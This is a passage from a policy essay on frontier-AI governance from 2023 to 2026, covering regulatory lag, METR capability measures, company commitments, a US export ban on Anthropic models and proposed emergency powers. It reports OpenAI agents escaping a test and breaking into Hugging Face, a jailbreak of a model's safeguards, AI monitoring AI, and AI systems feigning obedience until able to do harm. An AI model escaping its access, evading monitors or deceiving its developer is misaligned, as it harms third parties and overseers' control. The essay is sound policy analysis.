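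Narayanan and Kapoor draw a different lesson in their second essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They treat nuclear non-proliferation as an extraordinary intervention that took decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation. The United States invaded Iraq in 2003 over weapons programmes that no longer existed, and in June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed nuclear sites in Iran. Narayanan and Kapoor think enforcement was possible only because bombs need enriched uranium. In their view, AI has no equivalent bottleneck, so a similar regime would face "constant erosion", and one breakthrough that made training cheaper could undo it.

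They are right about the cost, which weakens any claim that the nuclear record is an example of ordinary governance. But they overstate the contrast with AI when they say that the nuclear regime, once built, did not need rebuilding every few years. Supplier countries tightened their export rules after India's test, and the IAEA changed its inspections after Iraq. These changes came more than fifteen years apart, though, and an AI regime would probably need changes much more often.

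Their argument is also mainly about misuse. Criminals need only a copy of a model, and chip controls do little to stop them. A race between governments depends on who can train the next frontier model, and the supply of chips limits that training as long as Belfield's assumptions hold. A treaty between Washington and Beijing on the largest training runs could therefore be useful even if older models spread everywhere. It would need only two governments and a few companies to comply, fewer than the Non-Proliferation Treaty has ever needed.

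North Korea showed that non-proliferation could not stop a government willing to endure almost any hardship to get a bomb. Still, non-proliferation made getting one hard enough that most governments did not try. Limits on chips could likewise make training a frontier model too expensive for most to try, but anyone who obtains a copy of the finished model avoids nearly all of that expense.

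## Whether lawmaking has kept up with AI, 2023 to 2026

The first limit on long-range missiles came twenty-three years after the first Soviet atomic bomb. Lawmaking within one country is usually faster, but it also lags behind the dangers it addresses. Regulatory lag is the time between recognition of a hazard and an enforceable duty that addresses it. The lag does more harm if the hazard grows while legislators debate. Judging whether lawmaking has kept up with AI therefore requires measuring both the delay and how much more capable AI became during it.

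### Measuring the lag

The date when a risk was recognized is harder to fix than the date when a duty became enforceable. For frontier AI, a reasonable choice for recognition is 30 May 2023, when the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Counting from Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* would make the lag about nine years longer, while counting from the Hugging Face break-in would mean it had hardly begun. A duty is enforceable once an authority can punish a company for ignoring it, so voluntary promises do not count, and a new law counts only when it takes effect.

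| Hazard | Recognition | Enforceable duty | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steamboat boilers | 1817, Philadelphia's panel proposes boiler tests | 1852, effective federal inspection | 35 years |
| Poisonous medicines | Autumn 1937, sulfanilamide deaths | June 1938, evidence of safety before sale | about 9 months |
| Unaffordable mortgages | September 2008, Lehman Brothers fails | January 2014, lenders must check that borrowers can repay | 64 months |
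| Frontier AI, California | May 2023 | January 2026, safety frameworks and incident reports | 31 months |
| Frontier AI, European Union | May 2023 | August 2025 for the duties, August 2026 for the power to fine | 38 months |
| Frontier AI, whole United States | May 2023 | None by December 2026 | at least 42 months |

Congress moved fastest in 1938, when it passed a drug law just after a disaster, but it had already debated that law for five years. At least one large investor had left the mortgage market in 2005 because the loans were getting worse. The drug and mortgage lags would both be longer if measured from the first warnings, as the AI figures are. California acted within 31 months of a warning, without waiting for a catastrophe.

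### What AI gained in the meantime

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has the best-known measure of AI progress. Its staff estimate how long a skilled person would need for each of a set of software and research tasks. They then give the tasks to a model and fit a curve that relates its success rate to task length, as *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains. The model's time horizon is the task length at which its success rate is 50%.

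If the horizon doubles every *d* months, then during a lag of *L* months it grows by a factor of 2^(*L*/*d*). With a doubling time of four months, a one-year lag means 2³, or eightfold, growth. That doubling time is a middle estimate among those in METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026):

| Models included | Doubling time | Growth during a one-year lag |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 197 days | 3.6 times |
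| Since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9 times |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 17 times |

METR estimates that GPT-4, the leading model when the chief executives signed their statement, had a time horizon of about 3.5 minutes. Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released a few weeks before California's law took effect, had one of 320 minutes, about 90 times as long. METR's margin of error for Opus 4.5 runs from 170 to 729 minutes, so the true increase could be anywhere from about 50-fold to about 200-fold.

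The margins of error widen as models improve, because few tasks are too hard for them. Lee (2026) reports in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at 12 hours, within a range of 5 to 66 hours, and that a METR researcher called the measurement "extremely noisy". METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 longest tasks and estimated the times for the rest. Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that the sample of people was small and biased and the tasks are unrealistic. A computer can score every task automatically, none involves working with other people, and mistakes carry a penalty in few of them.

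AI models can reliably complete only much shorter tasks in real work than benchmarks suggest. Using data OpenAI and Google published on how their own staff use AI, Naam calculates in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that models succeed 80 per cent of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. The task lengths extrapolated from benchmarks were 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. The task length at OpenAI also grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolated.

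Other evidence suggests that progress is speeding up. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four capability measures. METR's researchers worked inside Anthropic from August to October 2026, with access to data on unreleased models. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), they concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast (range 1.3 to 3 times) as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They very tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research.

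If time horizons also began to double twice as fast, a one-year lag would mean 64-fold growth. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, goes further, saying a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. But Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, so outsiders cannot check the conclusion. Naam also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. METR is confident that growth in computing does not explain it, and outsiders cannot settle that disagreement without Anthropic's data.

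Benchmarks and workplace data disagree partly because office work is messier than benchmark tasks. Breaking into a computer is closer to a benchmark task, since the attacker knows at once whether it worked and rarely needs a colleague's approval. Progress on benchmarks may therefore exaggerate how fast AI will change the economy but still be a fair guide to how fast its hacking ability grows. Eightfold growth a year is too uncertain to plan around, but even at METR's slowest estimate, the length of tasks AI can complete more than triples in the time a typical law takes to go from signature to enforcement.

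### The record from 2023 to 2025

| Date | Measure | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | Seven companies make voluntary safety commitments at the White House | Nine more joined by July 2024; the commitments never became law |
| October 2023 | President Biden's Executive Order 14110 makes developers report large training runs and safety tests | President Trump revoked it in January 2025 |
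| November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU sign a declaration on AI risk at Bletchley Park in Britain | No binding agreement followed |
| November 2023 | Britain and the United States announce AI safety institutes | Both survive under new names, and developers submit to their tests voluntarily |
| May 2024 | 16 companies promise at the Seoul summit to publish safety frameworks | 12 of an eventual 20 signatories had done so by March 2025 |
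| August 2024 | The EU's AI Act enters into force | Duties on general-purpose models took effect in 2025; the EU postponed those on high-risk uses |
| September 2024 | California's legislature sends SB 1047 to the governor | Gavin Newsom vetoed it |
| January 2025 | Trump orders agencies to remove barriers to American AI leadership | Still federal policy |
| September 2025 | Newsom signs SB 53 | In force since January 2026 |
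| December 2025 | New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signs the RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| December 2025 | Trump orders agencies to challenge state AI laws | Had stalled by June 2026 |

The only federal duty in the table, Biden's reporting requirement, lasted less than 15 months. Biden based it on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law meant for military supply, and the Commerce Department had not finished a permanent rule when Trump took office. By Narayanan and Kapoor's criteria, Biden's order was somewhat extraordinary because it bypassed Congress, which also made it easy to undo.

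Federal policy also changed in tone. At the Paris summit in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance warned that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry, and neither the United States nor Britain signed the summit's declaration. Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute that month, and the Trump administration renamed the American one the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June. MINT Research, a newsletter, traces the American change through government announcements. Congress did not always follow the president, and in July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill.

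Trump then tried to restrain the states on his own. His December order told the Justice Department to challenge "onerous" state laws and the Commerce Department to use broadband grants as leverage (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). Governors of both parties objected. The effort had stalled by the following summer (Broadband Breakfast, *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft*, 2026).

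California enacted SB 53 without the audit and shutdown requirements of an earlier bill, SB 1047. SB 1047 would have made developers of the largest models write safety plans, hire an outside auditor every year and be able to shut a model down. Newsom vetoed it, objecting that it covered models because they were expensive to train, regardless of their use, and could miss smaller models that were just as dangerous. Exactly one year later he signed SB 53, which requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, report serious incidents to the state and protect whistleblowers, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

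New York's legislature passed a stricter bill in June 2025 that would have banned releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Hochul had the ban removed and the fines cut before she signed the bill, and the final version closely follows California's law.

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and the original text had no specific rules for general-purpose models. The Act took three years and three months to become law. The technology changed in that time, and legislators added rules for general-purpose models during the negotiations.

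### Whether companies kept their promises

Voluntary commitments can fill the gap before a law takes effect if companies honour them. Jennifer Wang, Kayla Huang, Kevin Klyman and Rishi Bommasani tested whether they do in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025). They broke the eight commitments into specific criteria and gave each of the 16 signatories a percentage score based on public evidence that it had met them.

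OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, and the average was just over 50 per cent. Companies did worst on protecting their model weights from theft, where the average was 17 per cent and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

These scores measure what companies disclosed, so a company that guarded its weights well but said nothing about it would also score zero. High scores are hard to interpret too. OpenAI led the ranking a year before its agents escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face. Its published practices may have been the best in the industry, but they did not show whether its test environments were secure.

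The Seoul promise was easier to check, because anyone can see whether a company has published a safety framework. A month after the deadline, METR counted 12 companies that had, so eight of the 20 signatories had not. Most leading American developers had published one, but the promise covered more than publication. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its safety documentation about three weeks later. That August, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its commitments, which the company denied.

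Companies could also keep the promise and still have weak safeguards. In the summer of 2025, the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group that wants stricter rules, had independent experts grade seven developers on their safety practices. Anthropic got the best overall grade, a C+, and no company got above a D for its plans to keep very advanced AI under control. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause if it lacked adequate safeguards.

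The voluntary commitments were more useful as preparation for legislation than as a substitute for it. By asking companies to write safety frameworks, governments learned what these documents could contain, and SB 53 then made them compulsory for the largest developers.

### What binds developers at the end of 2026

Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand documents from developers of general-purpose models, test the models and impose the Act's fines. It can also require a company to restrict or withdraw a model. These powers took effect 12 days after OpenAI acknowledged the Hugging Face attack. Developers have until August 2027 to make models they released before August 2025 comply with the Act.

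The EU's rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, were due to take effect on the same day. Days earlier, the EU postponed most of them to December 2027, more than six and a half years after the Commission proposed the Act. It postponed those for AI built into regulated products to August 2028. Industry had asked for the delay partly because the technical standards companies needed were not ready.

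In 2026, Illinois legislators added yearly outside audits to the duties that California imposes. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, had vetoed such an audit requirement in 2024. California's new law on private verifiers, SB 813, does not require developers to hire one. Britain's Labour government promised in July 2024 to legislate for the most powerful models but had not introduced a bill by September 2026.

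Lawmakers have responded to AI quickly by the standards of other industries. American cars had been on the road for about seventy years before federal safety standards applied to them, and the first federal aviation law came 23 years after the first powered flight. The EU's duties on general-purpose models took effect less than three years after the release of ChatGPT. Legislators passed these rules while the worst harms were still predictions, and US state legislators kept passing AI laws after the president tried to stop them.

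Lawmaking has done much less to protect against the most dangerous models. Of the 11 measures in the table, only the AI Act and SB 53 legally bind a frontier developer in December 2026. Governments reversed or vetoed others, cut back the RAISE Act and postponed part of the AI Act. SB 53 had been in force for six months when OpenAI's agents escaped, but it makes a loss of control reportable only if someone dies or is injured. A break-in that hurt nobody would have to be reportable on other grounds, such as a model deceiving its developer to get around its controls.

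AI lawmakers compare well with those who regulated cars and aircraft, but neither technology became 90 times more capable while its laws were being written. A better test is whether a rule is still useful when it takes effect. SB 53 does fairly well on this test because developers must apply their frameworks to each new model, however capable. Its fixed threshold of 10²⁶ training operations does badly, as does any technical standard for a particular kind of test. A slow legislature can therefore still write useful law if it creates duties and powers that stay useful without amendment as AI changes, and leaves the technical details to someone who can revise them quickly.

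### Eighteen days in June

The executive branch can act within hours. On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an order on voluntary testing that gave the government no way to stop a release. Ten days later his administration stopped one by sending Anthropic a letter that barred all foreign nationals from its new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). A person close to the company told the *Financial Times* that it had 90 minutes to comply, in a report republished by The Irish Times as *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models* (2026).

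The ban was an export control. American law can treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export, so the ban covered foreign customers in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign staff. Anthropic switched off Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for everybody. The ban was the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model, according to National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026). The Associated Press called it the government's most significant step so far to restrict advanced models, in 1News' *New AI models taken offline after sudden Trump export ban order* (2026).

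Amazon's researchers had reported a jailbreak, a way of getting past Fable's safeguards to obtain information about software weaknesses. The letter gave no details. Anthropic reviewed a demonstration and said it revealed a few minor, already known weaknesses that other public models could find without a jailbreak. According to The Irish Times, agencies in the same department had tested Fable and approved it days before its release. The ban did not cover OpenAI's models, although they had shown comparable abilities.

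The government let some trusted American organisations use Mythos again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June, 18 days after the letter (Ghaffary and Eastland, *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model*). In return, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with officials on the release of future models, according to a letter that Reuters saw and The Straits Times quoted (*US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models*). Neither side explained what technical changes had settled the matter. OpenAI, which had limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, said that such oversight "should not become the long-term default" (NDTV Profit, *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5*, 2026).

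Weeks before the letter, Narayanan and Kapoor had warned of something very similar in their second essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. Resilience needs many agencies and legislators to cooperate, while the president can act alone to restrict a few companies. They argued that policymakers who fail at the ordinary work will end up taking extraordinary measures that are more burdensome and less effective. The June letter met all three of their criteria for an extraordinary measure, although Congress had passed the underlying export law.

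They also recalled that in the 1990s the American government restricted exports of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. Court rulings and executive action eventually undid the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking. The parallel with AI is imperfect, since encryption mainly protects its users, while a model that finds software weaknesses can be used to attack other people. But in June Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, described a similar harm, telling the *Financial Times* that the ban kept the models from allied governments just when they were supposed to be using them for defence.

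It is less certain that slow lawmaking caused the June episode. The administration was already in court with Anthropic over a Pentagon decision to label the company a supply-chain risk, and Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly linked the ban to that dispute. If the administration wanted to punish Anthropic, it might have done so whatever laws Congress had passed. Still, officials who believed that a released model was dangerous had no law designed for that situation, so they used one designed for something else.

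### A statutory emergency power

The FRONTIER Act would be such a law. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it on 23 July (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). It grew out of their June draft, the Great American AI Act, which defined catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or of causing more than $1 billion in property damage. The draft also included $300 million over three years for the federal testing centre, about ten times its current budget.

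Duties under the bill rise with a developer's size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Licensed verifiers would assess the very largest continuously. MINT Research describes an emergency procedure that differs from the June directive in almost every respect:

| | Directive of June 2026 | Order under the FRONTIER Act as introduced |
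|---|---|---|
| Source of the alarm | A report by Amazon, an investor in Anthropic | A licensed verifier, which must alert the Commerce Department within 72 hours |
| Grounds | National security, without details | An imminent catastrophic risk |
| Reach | Access by foreign nationals | Development, release or internal use |
| Duration | No end date | 45 days for a provisional order and 90 for a final one, renewable only on a new finding |

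A jailbreak that exposed a few known weaknesses would probably not count as an imminent catastrophic risk, so the bill might not have allowed the June ban. The bill might have applied to OpenAI's July test, which took place inside the company, if a verifier had noticed the danger in time. Such an order would still be precautionary, but Congress would have approved the power and set limits on it before the emergency began.

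Congress has yet to vote on the FRONTIER Act. According to Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, a House committee approved 11 other bills from the same package in July, but none had reached the floor by mid-September, and Obernolte called the process "frustratingly slow". The FRONTIER Act would replace the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. If the new federal duties took a year or more to begin, developers could temporarily have fewer obligations than they have now.

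Lau and colleagues report that by December Trahan was rewriting the bill to override only weaker state laws and to add audits of recursive self-improvement. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

The next Congress looks more favourable. Democrats won at least 259 of the 435 House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats in November. If they all supported an AI bill, they would need four Republican senators to reach the 60 votes that end a filibuster. A veto by Trump, who opposes binding rules, would be harder to overcome. An override takes 67 senators and 290 representatives, so Democrats would need 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republican representatives.

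Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for the career-advice charity 80,000 Hours and favours strong AI regulation, doubts that enough Republicans would join them without another shock. He notes that Congress can also attach funding for the testing centre to a defence bill that the president would hesitate to veto, and can make company staff answer questions under oath. Hearings would help with opacity, but they would not require companies to build safer systems.

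If the new Congress passed a frontier law by July 2027 and gave companies a year to prepare, as New York did, the law would bind them from July 2028. That would be just over five years after the chief executives signed their statement on extinction. American borrowers waited about as long for the mortgage rule after Lehman Brothers failed.

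## Learning from accidents when one may be too large to recover from

Steamboats, aircraft, medicines and banks mostly became safer through the same cycle. An accident did serious harm, investigators found the cause, lawmakers wrote a rule, and fewer accidents followed. Thompson describes this as normal for a new technology, with a period of "safety chaos" that ends when regulation catches up, as it did in meatpacking and coal mining.

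Coal mining also shows how many rounds of accident and reform it can take to make an industry safer. In December 1907 an explosion at Monongah, West Virginia, killed 362 miners, in a year when more than 3,200 American coal miners died at work. Congress set up the Bureau of Mines in 1910 to study the causes but gave its inspectors no right to enter a mine until 1941. Congress passed strong safety rules only in 1969, a year after an explosion at Farmington, also in West Virginia, killed 78. About ten American coal miners a year now die in accidents. The industry employs roughly a tenth as many people as in 1907, but the death rate per miner has fallen by more than 95 per cent.

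Regulators who already have authority can move much faster. In their first Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor cite the "flash crash" of May 2010, when automated trading seems to have helped push American share prices down steeply within minutes. Prices recovered most of the loss that afternoon, and five weeks later regulators approved automatic pauses in trading individual shares.

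In both cases, the people and institutions that had to learn from the accident survived it. Learning from accidents works only if a society can recover from the worst plausible loss.

Learning from accidents also requires small accidents that reveal the large danger. BP's managers took falling rates of minor injuries at the company's American refineries as a sign that the plants were safe. In March 2005 an explosion at the Texas City refinery killed 15 people, and an independent panel concluded that injury rates had been a poor guide to the risk of an explosion. An AI developer could similarly reduce its chatbot's errors every year and learn nothing about whether its agents might escape.

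### How many warnings come first

In a simple model, the chance of learning in time depends heavily on how many warning accidents happen for every unrecoverable one. Call this number *r*, and suppose that the accidents come in random order, that society acts after five warnings, and that its action ends the danger completely. Each accident then has a chance of *r*/(*r* + 1) of being a warning, so the chance that the first five are all warnings is (*r*/(*r* + 1))⁵. An unrecoverable accident comes before the fifth warning about 5 per cent of the time if *r* is 100 and about 76 per cent of the time if *r* is 3.

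| Warnings per unrecoverable accident | Society acts after 1 warning | After 5 warnings | After 20 warnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.5% | 2% |
| 100 | 1% | 5% | 18% |
| 10 | 9% | 38% | 85% |
| 3 | 25% | 76% | 99.7% |

The percentages are the chance that the unrecoverable accident comes first. Acting sooner greatly reduces this chance, but if warnings are scarce, it is still large even for a society that acts after a single accident.

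The assumption of a fully effective response is optimistic. The steamboat law of 1838 failed, and Congress passed a better one only after many more explosions. If the first response to AI accidents also fails and society waits for five more warnings, the risk at 100 to 1 rises from 5 to 9 per cent. Delay also raises the risk, from 5 to 22 per cent if 20 more accidents happen while legislators debate.

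The assumption that accidents come in random order could be wrong in either direction. Developers build weaker systems before stronger ones, so small accidents may tend to come early, which would make learning from accidents safer than the model implies. But a capable system might behave well until it could do serious harm, as Weil fears, and then the systems that matter most would give few warnings.

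The ratio depends partly on how the size of accidents varies. Viscusi and Zeckhauser (2012), in *Addressing Catastrophic Risks*, point out that catastrophes are rare but have "fat tails", meaning that the few that occur can include extreme outliers. In a common fat-tailed distribution, the chance that an accident is more than *x* times the size of the smallest is 1/*x*ᵃ, where a smaller *a* means a fatter tail. If accidents become unrecoverable at 10,000 times the size of the smallest, one accident in 10,000 is unrecoverable when *a* is 1, one in 100 when *a* is 0.5, and one in ten when *a* is 0.25. The computer scientist Aaron Clauset found an *a* of about 0.5 for deaths in wars between states.

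Nobody has recorded enough AI accidents to estimate *a*, and nobody knows whether large AI accidents would follow the same pattern as small ones. Researchers could learn more about the causes behind the ratio by finding out whether an escaped agent can copy itself faster than people can shut it down, whether the flaws behind minor failures are the same ones that could cause a disaster, and how many small accidents developers do not disclose.

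### Why rare, vast risks get neglected

Jonathan Wiener, a law professor at Duke University, has tried to explain why governments seldom act before a catastrophe of this kind. In the familiar tragedy of the commons, many people overuse a shared resource, such as a fishery. Societies often solve this problem because catches fall and prices rise while there is still time to agree on limits. In a 2005 book review, Wiener contrasted this with a "tragedy of the uncommons", in which a sudden, rare event comes without gradual warning and leaves little or no time to respond. He developed the idea in *The Tragedy of the Uncommons* (2016).

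Wiener gives three reasons for the neglect, according to CSER's *The Tragedy of the Uncommons*, a summary of a lecture for a Cambridge research centre:

- Unavailability. People judge a danger by how easily examples come to mind, and an unprecedented catastrophe has no examples.
- Mass numbing. Concern does not grow in proportion to the number of victims, so a million deaths feel much less than a thousand times worse than a thousand.
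- Underdeterrence. Courts cannot punish a company that the disaster has destroyed, and the courts themselves may not survive.

The New Republic's *Worst-Case Scenarios* adds that many people are optimistic about their own luck, and that people who remember officials exaggerating a past danger may dismiss the next one.

Wiener concludes that the best case for acting in advance is that we can't learn from experience, rather than that the risks are uncertain. This argument is narrower than a general call for caution. It doesn't apply to a new tutoring app, for example, because schools can try the app and stop using it, even though its harms are uncertain. The public also seems to neglect rare, catastrophic risks less than his account suggests. His review cites research showing that people sometimes exaggerate rare, dreaded risks, and AI mattered to many voters in November's midterm elections,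 though some were surely concerned about electricity bills.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, believes developers will get no second attempt at controlling advanced AI. In his essay *AGI Ruin* (2022), he reasons that they can safely test their methods of control only on systems too weak to kill everybody. At some point they will have to rely on those methods for a system strong enough to do so, in conditions that differ from every earlier test. Even thousands of recoverable failures might not prepare anyone for that situation, and if the methods fail then, nobody will be left to correct them.

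This conclusion requires a fairly sharp boundary between weak and dangerous systems. Narayanan and Kapoor expect a gradual path, on which organisations give an AI system important work only after it has done less important work reliably. In their example, a robot that stole paperclips because its owner wanted them quickly would be redesigned long before anyone trusted it with more important work. They see a system that pretends to be obedient as an engineering problem, since developers can examine its internals and use other AI systems to detect deception.

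Their reply is convincing for systems that people deploy on purpose. But OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test. Giving AI systems important work gradually protects people only if the systems stay within the access they are given.

### Steps, probabilities and the costs of caution

Optimists also argue that a catastrophe requires many steps, each of which defenders can block. In their second Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor note that a would-be bioterrorist has to obtain materials, get access to specialised equipment and learn skills that manuals don't fully explain. AI may supply information, but it does not remove the other obstacles.

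Suppose an attack needs five steps and the attacker has an even chance at each. One attempt in 32 succeeds. If better defences reduce the chance at each step to 30 per cent, only about one attempt in 410 does. But if AI raises the chance at each step from 50 to 70 per cent, one attempt in six succeeds. Even at one in 32, a hundred independent attempts have a 96 per cent chance of including at least one success. The need for several steps is therefore a good reason to defend each one, but a weaker reason to expect that no attack will succeed.

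Narayanan and Kapoor also believe that estimates of extinction risk are too unreliable to guide policy. A sound probability can come from counting similar events, as car insurers do, or from an exact model, as in poker. Neither is available for AI catastrophe, so forecasters report personal judgments. In a 2022 tournament, specialists in AI risk gave a median chance of 3 per cent that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. Superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, gave 0.38 per cent. According to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026), Dario Amodei has put the chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly", a less precise outcome than extinction, at one in four.

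Policy does not always need a precise estimate of risk. If a precaution costs $10 billion a year and halves the annual chance of a $10 trillion loss, it is worthwhile whenever that chance is above 0.2 per cent. But published estimates, when converted to annual chances over several decades, fall on both sides of that threshold, so Narayanan and Kapoor are right that the calculation cannot settle whether to act. Their criticism applies equally to inaction, because a government that declines to pay is in effect assuming, with no better evidence, that the chance is below 0.2 per cent.

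In "AI as Normal Technology", Narayanan and Kapoor compare catastrophic misalignment to the asteroid YR4. In early 2025 astronomers gave it about a 2 per cent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and further measurements then ruled out the impact. They call such a risk "speculative" because it may be zero, and research could show this. That is a good argument for funding research, which they support. However, the asteroid's path did not change while astronomers measured it, whereas developers will keep building more capable systems while researchers study the current ones.

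Narayanan and Kapoor say that without agreed probabilities, a liberal state should not restrict people's freedom based on controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Supporters of precaution can answer that bystanders have not agreed to bear the risk either.

Precaution can also do harm. In 1976 the American government vaccinated about 45 million people against a swine flu pandemic that never came, and stopped after the vaccine was linked to a paralysing nerve disorder in roughly one recipient per 100,000. Narayanan and Kapoor fear that nonproliferation, meaning policies that keep powerful AI in a few hands, could do harm too. If most businesses relied on the same few models, one flaw could expose all of them, as flaws in Microsoft Windows exposed computers to worms in the 2000s. Only staff at a few companies would have the deep access that safety research needs. Wiener favours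 precaution against unrecoverable risks, but notes in his review that a measure against one catastrophe can cause another, and that the list of conceivable catastrophes grows without limit as people consider less likely ones.

These costs come mainly from restricting who can use AI. Requiring developers to secure their test environments would not concentrate the market or deprive defenders of tools. Such a rule would be precautionary, but most objections to nonproliferation would not apply to it.

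### Resilience

Narayanan and Kapoor propose resilience as an alternative to nonproliferation. They take the idea from the legal scholars Marchant and Stevens, who contrast it with risk analysis and precaution, which come before harm, and liability, which comes after it. Resilience involves preparing to limit whatever damage occurs, so it does not depend on predicting which accident will happen.

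Narayanan and Kapoor's main example is cybersecurity. Early internet worms upset the balance between attackers and defenders, and 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites. Companies responded by paying "bug bounties" to people who reported flaws, building safer browsers and operating systems, testing software automatically and distributing repairs faster. Governments did not restrict access to computers. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that the transition was painful and that AI could upset the balance again. They want AI-assisted security testing for schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies, which have the weakest defences.

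Biosecurity proposals include having companies screen orders for synthetic DNA, governments track dangerous materials, and trusted experts try to misuse AI to find gaps. These measures would help against any biological attack, whether or not the attacker used AI.

In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026), a researcher at RAND, makes an economic case for the same policy. He borrows the sociologist Charles Perrow's concept of "normal accidents". In a complex system whose parts affect each other quickly, failures combine in ways that nobody foresees, so some accidents are inevitable however good the safety devices are. Jackson expects AI agents to cause many of them. A country that limits the damage could therefore gain more from AI than a rival that built advanced systems first. If he is right, resilience would reduce one of the pressures on states to race. But the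 case is weaker for the worst accidents, because a country must survive an accident to benefit from AI afterward.

Resilience also improves the odds in the warning model, because it makes some unrecoverable accidents recoverable. If *a* is 0.5, a society that could recover from losses 100 times larger would get ten times as many warnings for each unrecoverable accident. At the original ratio of 100 to 1, that would reduce the risk from 5 to 0.5 per cent.

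The main objection is that resilience was designed for storms, criminals and broken machines, and does not address an AI system that acts against its owners. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that the same defences work, since a well-secured computer keeps out AI agents as well as human hackers. Better security at Hugging Face might have stopped OpenAI's agents.

The answer is incomplete, because such a system starts inside the organisation that would have to stop it. It may write the organisation's code and do some of the monitoring. Krishnan (2026) reports in *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident* that Chris Painter, president of METR, told senators that agents act too fast and too often for people to supervise in detail, so companies use AI systems to monitor other AI systems. If the monitor shares the flaw of the system it watches, this second layer of defence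 adds little protection.

Narayanan and Kapoor partly concede this. They divide resilience measures into four groups, and they think three would help however AI develops: protecting institutions such as the free press, building technical expertise in government, and specific defences such as early warning systems and incident reporting. The fourth includes open-weight models and competition among developers, which they favour but which might make a superintelligent system harder to control. They want governments to pursue these measures cautiously and be ready to change course.

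### Whether the incidents of 2026 worked as warnings

The break-ins of 2026 were close to ideal warnings because they revealed a serious danger, did limited damage and left plenty of evidence. On 23 July, two days after OpenAI acknowledged that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, House members unveiled a bill that would let the government shut down or restrict risky models (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*). OpenAI tightened its security and briefly paused training in September, and California sued the company in November.

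The inquiry was weaker. When an airliner crashes in the United States, a federal board investigates and publishes the causes. No equivalent body exists for AI, and much of the public evidence came from the companies involved. In late September, *How Congress Should Investigate Threat from Rogue AI Agents* (Toh, 2026) urged Congress to examine systemic failures to inform regulation. A Senate subcommittee held a hearing the next day. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reports that Sam Altman declined an invitation to testify, and Krishnan reports that the senators did not agree on next steps.

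Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy then introduced a bill that would make developers criminally and civilly liable for failing to take reasonable safeguards if they knew, or should have known, that their agents could hack (MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*). By December, three broad frontier AI bills were also before Congress, each of which would let a new regulator block dangerous models (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*). One of them, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, would require government approval before release, the kind of licensing that Narayanan and Kapoor consider extreme. None of these bills had become law.

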